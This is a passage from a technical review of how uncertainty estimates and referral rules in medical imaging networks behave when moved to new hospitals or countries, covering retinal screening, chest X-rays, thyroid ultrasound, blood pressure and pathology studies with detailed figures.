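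The researchers compared twelve methods. Six use a single network: a plain network, Monte Carlo dropout and four versions of variational inference. The simplest version, called mean-field, gives every weight its own independent Gaussian distribution. The other six are ensembles of three such networks, and the ensemble of plain networks is an ordinary deep ensemble. The researchers trained each single-network method six times from different random starts. For the main results, they chose all settings using only American photographs, as a hospital would have to do if it didn't know where its network would be used.

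The researchers measure uncertainty as total entropy and score each network at every possible referral rate, the share of photographs it passes on to an expert.

### Networks that had never seen a severe case

Photographs of severe retinopathy are rare, so a real training set may contain very few of them. To imitate this, the researchers removed the two highest grades from the training data, which left 33,545 photographs. They tested the networks on 3,524 photographs, all with one of those two grades. Since every patient in this test set is sick, a network can't raise a false alarm, and its accuracy is the share of patients whose disease it detects.

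Referral worked as intended here, with accuracy rising steadily as more photographs were referred to experts. With Monte Carlo dropout, accuracy reached 100% near a referral rate of 50%. The plain network reached 100% at a referral rate nearly 20 percentage points higher. A clinic could plot accuracy against referral rate to work out how many photographs its experts must read to reach, say, 95% accuracy.

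Several variational inference methods other than dropout did worse than the plain network. The plain network, mean-field variational inference and one other variational method also gave low uncertainty to many of their wrong answers. These are missed cases of severe disease, and an expert who reads only the uncertain photographs would never see them.

This shift is probably milder than it sounds. Many signs of severe retinopathy are stronger versions of those seen in moderate retinopathy, although a few, such as bleeding into the gel inside the eye, are new. A severe case may therefore be on the correct side of the boundary between healthy and diseased, but further from it than anything in the training data. A network whose confidence grows with distance from the boundary would then be right to be confident. When the researchers added the severe cases to the American test photographs, the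 networks' AUC went up.

### From the United States to India

Switching to photographs from India had a much stranger effect. The table shows AUC, in per cent, for four of the twelve methods when the networks refer none, half or 70% of the photographs.

| | AUC, no referral | AUC, 50% referred | AUC, 70% referred | Accuracy, no referral | Accuracy, 50% referred | Accuracy, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
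| Plain network, US | 87.4 | 91.1 | 94.9 | 88.6 | 95.9 | 96.5 |
| Plain network, India | 92.2 | 80.1 | 55.4 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 85.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, US | 91.4 | 95.3 | 97.4 | 90.9 | 97.4 | 98.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, India | 94.0 | 87.4 | 65.3 | 86.8 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| Deep ensemble, US | 90.3 | 91.7 | 95.0 | 90.3 | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| Deep ensemble, India | 94.2 | 91.2 | 67.4 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 90.1 |
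| Mean-field, US | 83.3 | 85.5 | 88.2 | 85.7 | 94.5 | 95.9 |
| Mean-field, India | 91.4 | 93.8 | 93.0 | 84.1 | 92.1 | 92.7 |

Without referral, each of these methods had a higher AUC on the Indian photographs than on the American ones. Britain's National Health Service requires an automated screening system to detect at least 85% of diseased cases and to clear at least 80% of healthy ones. Only the two dropout methods met this standard on the American photographs, but nearly all twelve methods met it on the Indian ones. A hospital that checked only these figures would conclude that the change of country had not harmed the networks' performance.

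Referral then lowered the AUC in India. As the plain network referred its most uncertain photographs, its AUC on the rest fell from 92.2% to 80.1% and then to 55.4%, so it could barely tell sick patients from healthy ones in the photographs it was most certain about. The same procedure raised its AUC to 94.9% on photographs from the country where it was trained. The deep ensemble's AUC was still 91.2% at a referral rate of 50%, but dropped to 67.4% at 70%.

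The mean-field network was an exception. It had the lowest AUC of the four methods at home, but in India its AUC rose from 91.4% to 93.8% and was still 93.0% when it referred 70% of the photographs. On the severe cases, however, it was one of the methods with confident misses. Filos and colleagues, using a smaller network, found that the ensemble of dropout networks performed best in India. In RETINA, that ensemble's AUC fell to 62.3% at a referral rate of 70%, and an ensemble of mean-field networks did best with 94.2%. Neither study therefore gives hospitals a safe general rule for choosing a method.

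### Whether referral was worse than random

The results on the Indian photographs are more complicated than the researchers' conclusion that most methods' uncertainty estimates were "no better than random referral".

Random referral leaves the AUC unchanged on average. With nine of the twelve methods, the AUC was lower at a referral rate of 50% than without referral, so by this measure they did worse than random. An uncertainty estimate is worse than random if it gives wrong answers a lower uncertainty than correct ones, because the expert then reviews the correct answers and the mistakes go unreviewed. An appendix to the benchmark is therefore wrong to describe random uncertainty as the worst possible kind.

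Measured by accuracy, however, all twelve methods did better in India when they referred half of the photographs. The deep ensemble's accuracy rose from 87.5% to 92.4%. It misclassified about 111 of the roughly 1,464 photographs it accepted, while random referral would have left about 183 errors. Its uncertainty estimates were therefore still informative in India, but less so than in the US. Referring half of the photographs cut its error rate by 39% in India and by 71% in the US.

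The plain network and Monte Carlo dropout gained much less. In India, referring half of the photographs cut their error rates by only about 10%, compared with 64% and 71% in the home country. With 70% of photographs referred, the plain network's error rate was 14.6%, slightly higher than the 13.8% without referral. In this one case, referral was worse than random referral by both measures.

Accuracy and AUC can move in opposite directions. Suppose that a network accepts 300 photographs after referral, of which 290 are diseased and ten are healthy. It gives all the diseased photographs a disease probability of 0.99. It gives five of the healthy ones a probability of 0.99 and the other five 0.01. The network is right on 295 of the 300 photographs, so its accuracy is 98%.

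The AUC is calculated by comparing each diseased photograph with each healthy one. The diseased photograph has the higher score in half of these pairs, and the scores are equal in the other half. A tie counts as half a win, so the AUC is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The network is wrong about half of the ten healthy photographs, and those ten count for as much in the AUC as the 290 diseased ones.

Referral can produce such a group from a much better one. Before referral, the test set may have contained hundreds of healthy photographs with middling scores, which the network correctly ranked below the diseased ones. These healthy photographs have the highest entropy, so they go to the expert first, and the five confident mistakes make up a growing share of the healthy photographs that remain. Referring more photographs can't selectively remove the mistakes, because all 300 accepted photographs have the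 same entropy of 0.08 bits.

The researchers attribute the fall in AUC at high referral rates to the network having to refer photographs on which it is both confident and correct. Referring these can lower the AUC only if the network is confident but wrong about some of the photographs it keeps.

It matters a great deal to patients which group the mistakes are in. If we swap the groups, so that 290 accepted photographs are healthy and ten are diseased, accuracy is still 98% and the AUC still 0.75, but the network now misses half of the sick patients whose photographs it accepted. The AUC and accuracy in the benchmark's main results don't distinguish between these situations. The plain network's AUC of 55.4% and accuracy of 85.4% are roughly what we would expect if nearly all the accepted photographs got the same answer and one in seven of those answers was wrong. A clinic would need to know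 whether that answer was "healthy" or "diseased", which it can learn only by counting missed cases and false alarms separately.

### Possible reasons for the failure

One possible cause is the prevalence shift, since the Indian collection has twice the share of diseased photographs. The researchers tested this by randomly drawing 10,000 photographs from the Indian set, with repeats, to match the American set's mix of the five grades. Without referral, the networks performed even better than before. Referral also worked slightly better, but at high referral rates it was still much worse than on the American set. The mix of grades is therefore not the main cause. That leaves differences in cameras, patients or both, which the benchmark can't separate.

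Some of the failure may also come from image processing that had been tuned to American cameras. Before training, the researchers subtracted the average colour around each point, a step they copied from the winner of a public competition on the American photographs. The size of the area they averaged over affects how much fine detail survives. When they varied this size, the deep ensemble's AUC in India improved significantly at referral rates between 40% and 70%.

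Labelled photographs from the new country can help with such choices. In a separate experiment, the researchers used 733 Indian photographs they had set aside, together with American ones, to choose each method's settings. This significantly affected both calibration error and referral curves. The approach is realistic for a clinic that can have a few hundred photographs graded, but not for one that needs a reliable network on the first day.

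The exact size of the drop in AUC is also uncertain. The deep ensemble's 67.4% has a standard error of 7.3 points, and the plain network's 55.4% has a standard error of 4.3 points. Each method's ensembles were drawn from the same six networks and overlap, so their standard errors probably understate how much the results would vary with entirely new networks. The drop from over 90% is still far too large to be due to chance.

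### Networks built on a retinal foundation model

RETINA's networks predate retinal foundation models, which learn from very large collections of unlabelled eye photographs. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Mardhani, 2026) tested whether one of these models, RETFound, makes uncertainty estimates more reliable. RETFound turns each photograph into a list of 1,024 numbers. Mardhani left the model unchanged and trained only a small final layer, called a head, that turns these numbers into a probability of disease. He used the same Indian collection as RETINA and a larger Chinese one, DDR, with the same cutoff between healthy and diseased.

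One of the heads uses a simplified version of SNGP, a method designed to make uncertainty grow with distance from the training data. In principle, this addresses a problem with ordinary networks, which tend to become more confident far from familiar inputs. Mardhani trained the head on Indian photographs and checked it on 366 others from the same collection. It missed 3 of 154 diseased cases and raised 30 false alarms, while an ordinary head missed 17 and raised 27. After the SNGP head referred the 73 most uncertain photographs, it missed no diseased cases among the remaining 293.

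Mardhani then applied the same head to 1,878 Chinese photographs without retraining it. The head missed 616 of 844 diseased cases. Its AUC fell from 97.1% to 58.3%, and its calibration error rose from 0.029 to 0.217. When it referred the most uncertain 20% of the photographs, those it accepted still included 519 missed cases.

Random referral of 20% would have left about 493 misses, so the head's uncertainty was worse than random at finding missed disease. It was better at finding false alarms, which fell from 137 to 59. Misses and false alarms together fell from 753 to 578, slightly below the roughly 602 that random referral would have left. As in RETINA, counting all errors alike makes referral look better than it would to a clinic mainly worried about missed disease. A different uncertainty measure, based on the variance the SNGP head calculates, did a little better and left 478 misses.

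The foundation model's 1,024-number lists still contained the relevant information, since an ordinary head trained on lists from Chinese photographs reached an AUC of 86.9%. A Bayesian head, also trained on Chinese photographs, missed 129 cases. Referring the 20% of photographs it was least certain about reduced the misses to 72, compared with about 103 under random referral. Uncertainty estimates were therefore useful again once the final layer was trained on local data, though a clinic would still miss 72 cases among about 1,500 photographs.

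These results come from a single-author preprint that tested only the SNGP head on the transfer from India to China. It is therefore unclear whether an ordinary head would have failed as badly, and Mardhani warns against concluding that SNGP doesn't work in general. The Indian results may also be too favourable, because they come from validation photographs, which researchers normally use to choose between versions of a network. The study does show that using a foundation model and a distance-aware method does not guarantee a safe transfer.

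### Lowering the threshold instead

A drop in missed cases doesn't by itself prove that an uncertainty estimate is useful. A network normally answers "diseased" when the predicted probability of disease is above 50%. If a clinic lowers this threshold to 20% or 3%, the network will miss fewer sick patients without any new uncertainty method. Mardhani included lowering the threshold as a control.

On the Indian photographs, the SNGP head had no misses at a threshold of 20%, but it raised 67 false alarms. With the usual threshold and the 73 most uncertain photographs referred to a person, it had no misses and only about 14 false alarms among the photographs it accepted. But the two methods require human attention in almost the same number of cases, 216 of 366 with referral and 221 with the lower threshold, counting both the referred photographs and those classified as diseased. Referral may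 still take less time, since an expert can read a doubtful photograph more quickly than a clinic can examine a patient after a false alarm.

Low thresholds caused far more false alarms on the Chinese photographs. An ordinary head trained on Chinese data had no misses at a threshold of 3%, but it gave false alarms for 928 of the 1,034 healthy photographs. For the head from India, a threshold of 1% reduced the misses from 616 to 10 but gave false alarms for 1,018 healthy photographs. At that threshold, the network hardly screens patients at all, because it refers nearly everyone to a doctor.

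### A benchmark of three eye diseases

*Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison in this field. It uses more than 242,000 photographs from 32 public collections and covers diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma (damage to the optic nerve) and age-related macular degeneration (damage to the centre of the retina). The researchers tested a general-purpose vision model, the retinal foundation model RETFound-Green, and a version of the general-purpose model trained with a rule meant to improve calibration. As in Mardhani's study, they trained only a small head on top of each model.

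They compared the network's output probability with Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of five heads and test-time augmentation. Test-time augmentation runs the network on 20 randomly altered copies of a photograph, averages the predictions and uses their spread as the uncertainty. The table shows results for the general-purpose model.

| | Calibration error of output probability | Largest accepted share with at most 5% errors, output probability | Largest accepted share with at most 5% errors, test-time augmentation | Error rate at 90% accepted, output probability | Error rate at 90% accepted, test-time augmentation |
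|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma | 0.171 | 43.7% | 60.8% | 14.5% | 10.8% |
| Macular degeneration | 0.257 | 4.7% | 57.3% | 18.6% | 12.2% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.045 | 3.6% | 1.6% | 24.5% | 25.0% |

Predictions for diabetic retinopathy had by far the best calibration but the worst results for selective prediction. If a clinic tolerated no more than 5% errors, even the best combination of model and method could accept only 6% of these photographs, and experts would have to read the other 94%. The predicted probabilities matched accuracy on average, but too few predictions had a high enough probability of being right.

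Test-time augmentation greatly improved selective prediction for the other two diseases, partly by making the predictions more accurate and partly by ranking errors better. For macular degeneration, it cut the general-purpose model's Brier score from 0.156 to 0.112. With RETFound-Green, it lowered the AUC for macular degeneration from 88.3% to 81.0% but still improved selective prediction. For diabetic retinopathy, it made selective prediction worse with all three models.

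Selective prediction was worse with the spread of the five ensemble heads' predictions as the uncertainty measure than with a single network's output probability, for all nine combinations of disease and model. This is only limited evidence against ensembles, because the spread leaves out the uncertainty that all five heads share about an ambiguous photograph. With total entropy, which includes this uncertainty, the ensembles did about as well as a single network or slightly worse. All five heads also receive the same features from one unchanged model, so their predictions can differ much less than those of the separately trained networks in a normal deep ensemble.

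Jebeli and colleagues also used conformal prediction, which a later section explains, to produce sets of answers that should contain the true one 90% of the time. Coverage ranged from 86% to 95% across diseases, models and methods. Without the conformal step, it was between 0% and 37%, but little can be learned about the networks from these low figures because many of the uncorrected sets must have been empty. With only two possible answers, sets that always contained the network's preferred answer would have been right far more often. The researchers did not systematically measure the size of the conformal sets, which matters because a set that contains both "healthy" and "diseased" is always correct but leaves the whole decision to the doctor.

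None of these results come from testing in an unfamiliar country. The researchers used a random fifth of the test photographs to set up the conformal step and tested on the rest, so both groups came from the same mix of collections. Many of those collections also supplied training photographs. DDR, for example, supplied most of the test photographs for diabetic retinopathy, and its remaining photographs were in the development data. The networks therefore had trouble with diabetic retinopathy on photographs fairly similar to their training data, and the 86–95% coverage applies only to clinics whose photographs resemble the test mix.

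## Chest X-rays and thyroid scans at another hospital

A diagnostic network's developers also use labelled scans from the original hospital to choose settings such as the temperature T, which corrects the network's confidence, and the level of uncertainty above which a scan goes to a doctor. Another hospital with no labelled scans of its own has to use these settings unchanged.

### A temperature fitted on 202 X-rays

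In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two older network designs, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on 191,027 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public Stanford collection. The networks estimate the probability of pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and of pleural effusion (fluid in the same space). The researchers fitted a separate T for each network and condition on 202 other CheXpert images. They then tested the networks and T values, unchanged, on about 1,800 images from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital.

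| | AUC at home (%) | AUC in Boston (%) | Fitted T | ECE in Boston, before and after scaling | Confidence on wrong answers in Boston, before and after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, pneumothorax | 91.4 | 83.6 | 0.805 | 0.022, 0.028 | 83.3%, 86.4% |
| ResNet, effusion | 93.2 | 85.5 | 0.746 | 0.181, 0.181 | 72.1%, 76.4% |
| DenseNet, pneumothorax | 93.5 | 81.0 | 0.820 | 0.049, 0.046 | 79.1%, 81.9% |
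| DenseNet, effusion | 92.6 | 85.3 | 0.764 | 0.100, 0.105 | 70.2%, 74.1% |

AUC fell by 7.3 to 12.5 points. All four temperatures were below 1 because the networks were underconfident on the 202 images from the home hospital. In Boston, temperature scaling barely changed the calibration error, but it raised the average confidence on wrong answers in every case.

A raw score of 2 means a confidence of 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 88%. Dividing the score by T = 0.8 gives 2.5, or 92%. The answer doesn't change, and the increase is the same whether it is right or wrong. Any T below 1 therefore always raises the confidence on wrong answers, so the four increases follow from the fitted temperatures and aren't independent findings.

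Confidence on wrong answers is also a poor measure by itself, since a network could score almost perfectly by giving every scan a confidence of 51%. A better argument against the correction is that it didn't improve the Brier score, which also rewards higher confidence in correct answers. The score stayed the same for DenseNet on pneumothorax and got worse by 0.001 to 0.005 in the other three cases.

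The effect matters most at a hospital that uses a fixed cutoff. If a radiologist rechecks every scan on which the network's confidence is below 90%, a correction with T = 0.8 raises scans from just over 85% to 90%, and the radiologist no longer rechecks them. Hekler and colleagues' newer networks lost a similar safety margin on damaged photographs.

The study's main weakness is its small home sample. Zhang and colleagues put the share of pneumothorax cases in CheXpert at 3.5%, which would be about seven of the 202 images, and they give no error margins for the temperatures. They also used the same images to choose the best version of each network. A network chosen this way tends to look better on those images than on new ones, which can push the fitted temperature down. A larger sample might have given temperatures that were closer to 1 and did less harm.

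The small sample also casts doubt on another of the study's findings. DenseNet had the higher AUC for pneumothorax at home, but ResNet did better in Boston. The researchers conclude that a hospital shouldn't choose a network by its results at home. That may be good advice, but ResNet's AUC at home has a 95% confidence interval from 80.9% to 98.9%, so DenseNet may not have been the better network there.

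To explain the reversal, the researchers made heat maps of the image areas that most influenced each confident answer. The map centred on the upper right lung in 15 of the 18 cases where DenseNet was confident and right about a pneumothorax, and in all eight of its confident false alarms. The researchers suggest that many pneumothorax cases in CheXpert happen when a doctor inserts a catheter on the right side, so DenseNet may have learned the location instead of the disease. But there are few heat maps, and the researchers judged them by eye.

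### Why a low calibration error can mislead

ResNet's calibration error for pneumothorax was lower in Boston (0.022) than at its home hospital (0.080), although its AUC fell. The researchers think that the higher share of pneumothorax cases in Boston, 5.9%, happened to offset the network's underconfidence. The small home sample may also explain part of the difference, because splitting 202 images into 15 bins produces a sizeable calibration error by chance, even for a perfectly calibrated network.

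A low calibration error is also easy to achieve for a rare condition. A model that gave every patient in Boston the average rate of pneumothorax, 5.9%, as their probability would be perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.059 × 0.941, or about 0.056. DenseNet's Brier score was 0.057. Its AUC of 81% shows that it separates patients with pneumothorax from those without it, but by Brier score its probabilities were no more useful than the average rate.

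Some of the shift may come from labels instead of images. Many labels in these collections mark a finding as "uncertain". The researchers counted these findings as disease in training but left such cases out of the Boston test. The networks were therefore trained on a broader definition of disease than the one used to test them, and the study doesn't separate the effect of this mismatch from the effects of differences in equipment or patients.

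In most comparisons, calibration was worse for the Boston patients whose X-rays showed only one condition than for the rest. These cases are simpler, but they are less like the training data because most sick patients in CheXpert have several conditions at once. A hospital can't easily tell by looking at its scans which ones will be unfamiliar to a network.

### Whether the best correction at home is the best elsewhere

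Temperature scaling is only one way to improve calibration, and a hospital might compare several methods on its own data to find a better one. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) tested such comparisons using models that match images to written descriptions, such as the name of a disease. They left most of each model unchanged and adjusted a short text prompt using 16 examples for each answer. They then applied seven calibration methods to eight models and ranked the methods, first on the original data and then on data from elsewhere. The data included eye photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays.

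They compared the rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average across the 30 comparisons was −0.06. Seventeen correlations were negative and 13 positive, and none of the positive ones was statistically significant.

The lack of significant results is weak evidence because each ranking has only seven methods. About 18 of the 21 pairs of methods would have to keep their order for a result to be significant. The average near zero is stronger evidence, because it would be clearly positive if good methods usually stayed good. However, the 30 comparisons share models and data, so they are not independent.

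During training, the study's own calibration method widens the gap between the raw score of the correct answer and the scores of the others, and keeps these gaps similar from image to image. It had the lowest calibration error in 10 of 12 settings on the original data but in only 4 of 12 on shifted data.

In one setting, the researchers used QuiltNet, a model built for tissue slides, to grade eye photographs. On photographs from the same source as the tuning data, their method lowered the model's calibration error from 0.035 to 0.024. On photographs from elsewhere, it raised the error from 0.154 to 0.237. Another method, which relies more on what the model learned before tuning, had an error of 0.035 on photographs from the same source and 0.087 on those from elsewhere. Part of the difference between the two methods comes from accuracy, which was 28% with the researchers' method and 51% with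 the other.

The results for chest X-rays were less dramatic. With BioMedCLIP, a model trained on a broad range of biomedical images and text, the new method lowered the calibration error from 0.078 to 0.057 on the original X-ray collection and from 0.090 to 0.080 on a second one. With MedCLIP, a different medical model, it lowered the error from 0.240 to 0.200 on the original collection and from 0.290 to 0.280 on the second. The benefit was therefore smaller by half or more on the second collection. MedCLIP's calibration was also worse there, even though its accuracy was higher (79%, compared with 66% on the original).

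### A thyroid rule that referred most scans

Other settings determine which cases a network handles. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) built a rule for thyroid nodules, which are lumps in a gland in the neck. Most are benign, but a doctor may biopsy a suspicious one, taking cells with a fine needle to check for cancer.

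The researchers trained an ensemble of five networks on TN5000, a collection of 5,000 ultrasound images of which 71.5% show cancer. Their rule works in two steps:

1. It sends an image to a radiologist if the five networks disagree too much, as measured by mutual information.
2. For the remaining images, it suggests "no biopsy" if the average probability of cancer is very low and "biopsy" if it is very high. Images in between also go to the radiologist.

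The second step is necessary because five networks can agree that an image is ambiguous. The limit on disagreement is strict. In the version that let 80% of the home images through the first step, the limit was about 0.01, calculated with natural logarithms. For an image with a predicted probability near 50%, the five networks' probabilities can have a standard deviation of at most about seven percentage points.

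The researchers chose the limits using a separate set of 400 home images. They aimed for at least 98% of the cases given a "no biopsy" suggestion to be benign and at least 95% of those given a "biopsy" suggestion to be cancer. At home, the ensemble's AUC was 93.8% and its calibration error was 0.014.

They then trained a final ensemble on TN5000, froze it and its limits, and applied them to 614 images from another collection, TN3K. The AUC fell to 78.7% and the calibration error rose to 0.190. Their main external test used limits meant to let 50% of images through the first step, but only 126 (20.5%) passed. Of those, 26 had intermediate probabilities, so 514 images in total went to the radiologist.

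| | Home, 80% limit | TN3K, 80% limit | TN3K, 50% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to a radiologist | 31.1% | 63.0% | 83.7% |
| "No biopsy" suggestions that were benign | 429 of 443 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| "Biopsy" suggestions that were cancer | 2,852 of 3,000 | 138 of 221 | 72 of 94 |

A favourable reading of these results is that the rule worked as a safety device. The networks' predictions differed more on unfamiliar images, so the rule held back most of them, and no patient with cancer received a "no biopsy" suggestion. By contrast, in the eye-screening study from India to China, a network missed hundreds of diseased patients even after referring its most uncertain cases.

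On the other reading, the rule was no longer useful for triage. It ruled out a biopsy for only 1% of images and left five of every six for a radiologist to read. It also wasn't cautious enough. Only 77% of the patients it suggested for biopsy had cancer, well short of the 95% target. The other 22 patients might have had a needle biopsy for a benign nodule.

The six correct "no biopsy" suggestions are too few to show that the rule selected safer cases. Counting every probability below 50% as a "benign" answer, 83.7% of the ensemble's benign answers on TN3K were right. Six answers drawn at random from that group would all be right about a third of the time (0.837⁶ ≈ 0.34).

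The "biopsy" suggestions allow a better test. Of the TN3K images that the ensemble considered more likely than not to be cancer, 54.5% were cancer. Among those that received a suggestion under the 50% limit, the share was 76.6%, so the rule could still select more reliable predictions of cancer. Across both kinds of suggestion, 78 of 100 were right, compared with 66.8% of the ensemble's answers on the whole collection.

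With the 80% limit, however, only 144 of 227 suggestions (63.4%) were right, slightly worse than the ensemble's accuracy with no referral. The rule referred most of the ensemble's "benign" answers to the radiologist, so almost all the suggestions were for a biopsy. This lowered accuracy because, on TN3K, the ensemble's "cancer" answers were much less reliable than its "benign" ones.

TN3K also has fewer cancers, 38.4% of images compared with 71.5% in TN5000, and this alone makes "biopsy" suggestions less reliable. With the 80% limit, the rule suggested biopsy for 79.8% of cancers and 10.4% of benign nodules on TN5000. If those rates had stayed the same on TN3K, about 83% of the suggestions would have been cancer, but only 62% were. So the change in prevalence explains roughly 12 of the 33 points lost, and the rest comes from worse performance on the images themselves. One possible cause is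 how the researchers cropped the images, since TN5000 marks each nodule with a box and TN3K with an outline.

Mutual information may also have been a poor choice for the first step. On images from the original hospital, both the ensemble's average probability and the variance of the five networks' predictions ranked errors better. The external results cover only the rule based on mutual information, so another measure might have worked better at the other hospital.

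### When the answer is a number

An estimate of blood pressure is a number, so the network's uncertainty is a range around it. Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift*, trained networks to estimate blood pressure from a light sensor that records the pulse through the skin, then tested them on four outside collections. One contains very short recordings from 218 people with heart or blood-vessel disease. For systolic pressure (the higher of the two usual readings), the uncertainty that single networks reported rose from 10.9 mmHg on data from the original source to 12.6 mmHg on this collection, while their average error rose from 12.8 to 19.3 mmHg. If errors followed the bell curve that these networks assume, the average error would be about 0.8 times the stated uncertainty. The actual error was about 1.5 times that expected value on the original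 data and 1.9 times on the new patients. Disagreement within an ensemble of five networks responded more strongly to the shift, rising from 4.0 to 10.7 mmHg.

Unlike the X-ray study, this one found that corrections fitted on home data mostly helped on outside data too. On the same outside collection, the best correction lowered the ensemble's score for the quality of its ranges from 99.6 to 89.1 mmHg. This score is the width of a range plus a penalty whenever the true value falls outside it, so lower is better. The direction of the correction may explain why the two studies differ. The blood-pressure networks' ranges tended to be too narrow on home data, so the corrections widened them, which was also the right change for harder data. The X-ray networks were underconfident on home data, so correcting them reduced their stated uncertainty, leaving it too low for the Boston data. However, for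 ensembles trained to predict only the blood pressure and not a range, two of the corrections made the score on the outside collection substantially worse.

### Resetting the rule with local cases

A hospital might avoid these failures by labelling some of its own scans and refitting the temperature and limits to them, instead of using frozen settings. Sadib and colleagues recommend this, but neither they nor Zhang and colleagues tested it.

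The cheapest correction requires only the local share of sick patients. If nothing but the prevalence has changed, the odds of disease for each patient change by a fixed factor:

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds).

The odds of cancer are about 2.51 to 1 in TN5000 and 0.62 to 1 in TN3K, so a model's predicted odds should be multiplied by 0.25 to correct for the difference. A stated probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes 2.24 to 1, or 69%. Every probability should be lower on TN3K, even if the images are otherwise the same. But the earlier calculation showed that most of the loss in reliability on TN3K had other causes.

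A hospital with labelled scans can also fit a new temperature, but the thyroid ensemble would still have an AUC of 78.7%. New limits could make its suggestions reliable again, but probably only by referring even more patients.

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) developed a more ambitious rule called CoDoC in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic network unchanged and uses only its score for each scan. It learns at which scores clinicians are more likely to be right than the network, and refers only scans with those scores to clinicians.

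To fit the rule, a hospital needs three facts about each past case: the network's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy. CoDoC estimates how the scores are distributed in four groups: sick patients clinicians caught, sick patients they missed, healthy patients they cleared and healthy patients for whom they raised a false alarm. From these four distributions, it calculates how many correct answers the hospital would gain or lose by referring the scans with a given score to clinicians. Suppose many women score just above the network's cutoff for cancer, but most of them are healthy and clinicians usually recognise this. Referring their scans removes many false alarms and misses few cancers.

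Dvijotham and colleagues smooth the curves because a hospital has few confirmed cancers, and without smoothing, many pairs of cutoffs fit the past cases equally well. The thyroid study had a similar problem. When its researchers repeated their procedure on five different parts of TN5000, the probability needed for a "biopsy" suggestion ranged from 55% to 92%, and the share of images sent to the radiologist ranged from 23% to 39%. So 400 labelled images were too few to set the limits reliably, even without a shift.

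In British breast screening, two readers examine each mammogram, and a further opinion may settle disagreements. In a test on 25,856 women, CoDoC correctly cleared 96.9% of healthy women, compared with 96.1% for the readers alone, and found about the same share of cancers. It also saved about 1.4 human readings per case. In tuberculosis screening with chest X-rays from Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false alarms by 5–15% for three of five commercial networks. For the other two, the researchers found that no rule based on the network's score could have improved the results significantly.

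These results support local fitting, but they don't show how well a rule works outside the place where it was fitted. For mammography, the researchers fitted CoDoC on cases from the same programmes in which they tested it. The tests also used past records, and Google DeepMind's (2023) announcement of the system described the medical setting as hypothetical.

Some later studies come closer to clinical use. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) describes a similar rule for grading liver scarring. At the home hospital, the rule referred 36 of 192 patients to a radiologist, whose answer was better than the network's for 23 of them. In two outside groups, referral helped in 19 of 26 cases and 3 of 4 cases, which is encouraging, but the numbers are small. *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray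 Abnormalities* (2024) followed new patients at several sites. With a cutoff set in advance, the network was no worse than ten experienced radiologists by the study's criteria. This shows that a fixed cutoff can hold up in new patients, but the network had no option to refer difficult cases.

None of these studies establishes a minimum number of local labels. For the British test, Dvijotham and colleagues fitted CoDoC on 12,169 cases, of which 243 were cancers, and used another 48,586 to choose between versions of it. For a separate American collection, they used 7,074 examinations, of which only about 30 included a cancer. The test set had about as few cancers, so CoDoC's improvement in cancer detection over the network alone, from 86.7% to 96.7%, amounts to about three patients.

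The number also depends on what a hospital wants to check. A hospital would need about 200 of the thyroid rule's "biopsy" suggestions with known diagnoses to estimate their reliability to within three percentage points, if that reliability is near the 95% target. At the rate seen on TN3K with the 50% limit, that would take about 1,300 images. The "no biopsy" suggestions are much harder to check. A hospital would need about 149 of them without a single cancer to be 95% sure that fewer than 2% are wrong. The rule made only six such suggestions in 614 images, so at that rate it would need about 15,000 images to produce 149.

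## Tissue slides from other laboratories

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope. A laboratory preserves, cuts and stains the tissue and, increasingly, scans the slide. Every step varies between laboratories. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (2026) lists tissue processing, scanners, staining, section thickness and the mix of patients among the influences on a network's errors, and argues that each laboratory and scanner needs its own validation. Changing the scanner alone can cause a shift. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) notes that differences in focus, compression and colour processing can alter what a network extracts from the same slide.

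These are mostly covariate shifts, because the tissue still calls for the same diagnosis. A different mix of patients can add a prevalence shift.

A scanned slide is too large for a network to process at once, so researchers cut it into hundreds or thousands of square tiles. The network makes a prediction for each tile, and the researchers must then combine these predictions and their uncertainties into one answer for the patient.

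### A threshold fixed in advance

*Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology* (2022) provides the strongest evidence that an uncertainty threshold can work at other hospitals. Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues trained networks to distinguish adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma, two types of lung cancer that doctors treat differently. They used 941 slides, about half of each type, from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection to which many hospitals contributed.

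Earlier studies had chosen their thresholds by hand, when they already knew how uncertainty was distributed in the validation data. A hospital can't do this for future patients. Dolezal and colleagues used only training data:

1. The network processes each tile 30 times with dropout switched on. The mean of the outputs is the tile's prediction, and their standard deviation is its uncertainty.
2. On slides held back from the training set, the researchers find the uncertainty limit that best separates wrong tile predictions from right ones. They maximise the share of wrong predictions above the limit plus the share of right predictions below it.
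3. They discard all tiles above the limit. The average prediction of the remaining tiles becomes the slide's prediction, and their average uncertainty becomes the slide's uncertainty.
4. They set a limit for whole slides in the same way. Slides above it are "low-confidence" and get no answer.

They then froze both limits and tested the network on CPTAC, a collection from several institutions, and on patients from the Mayo Clinic.

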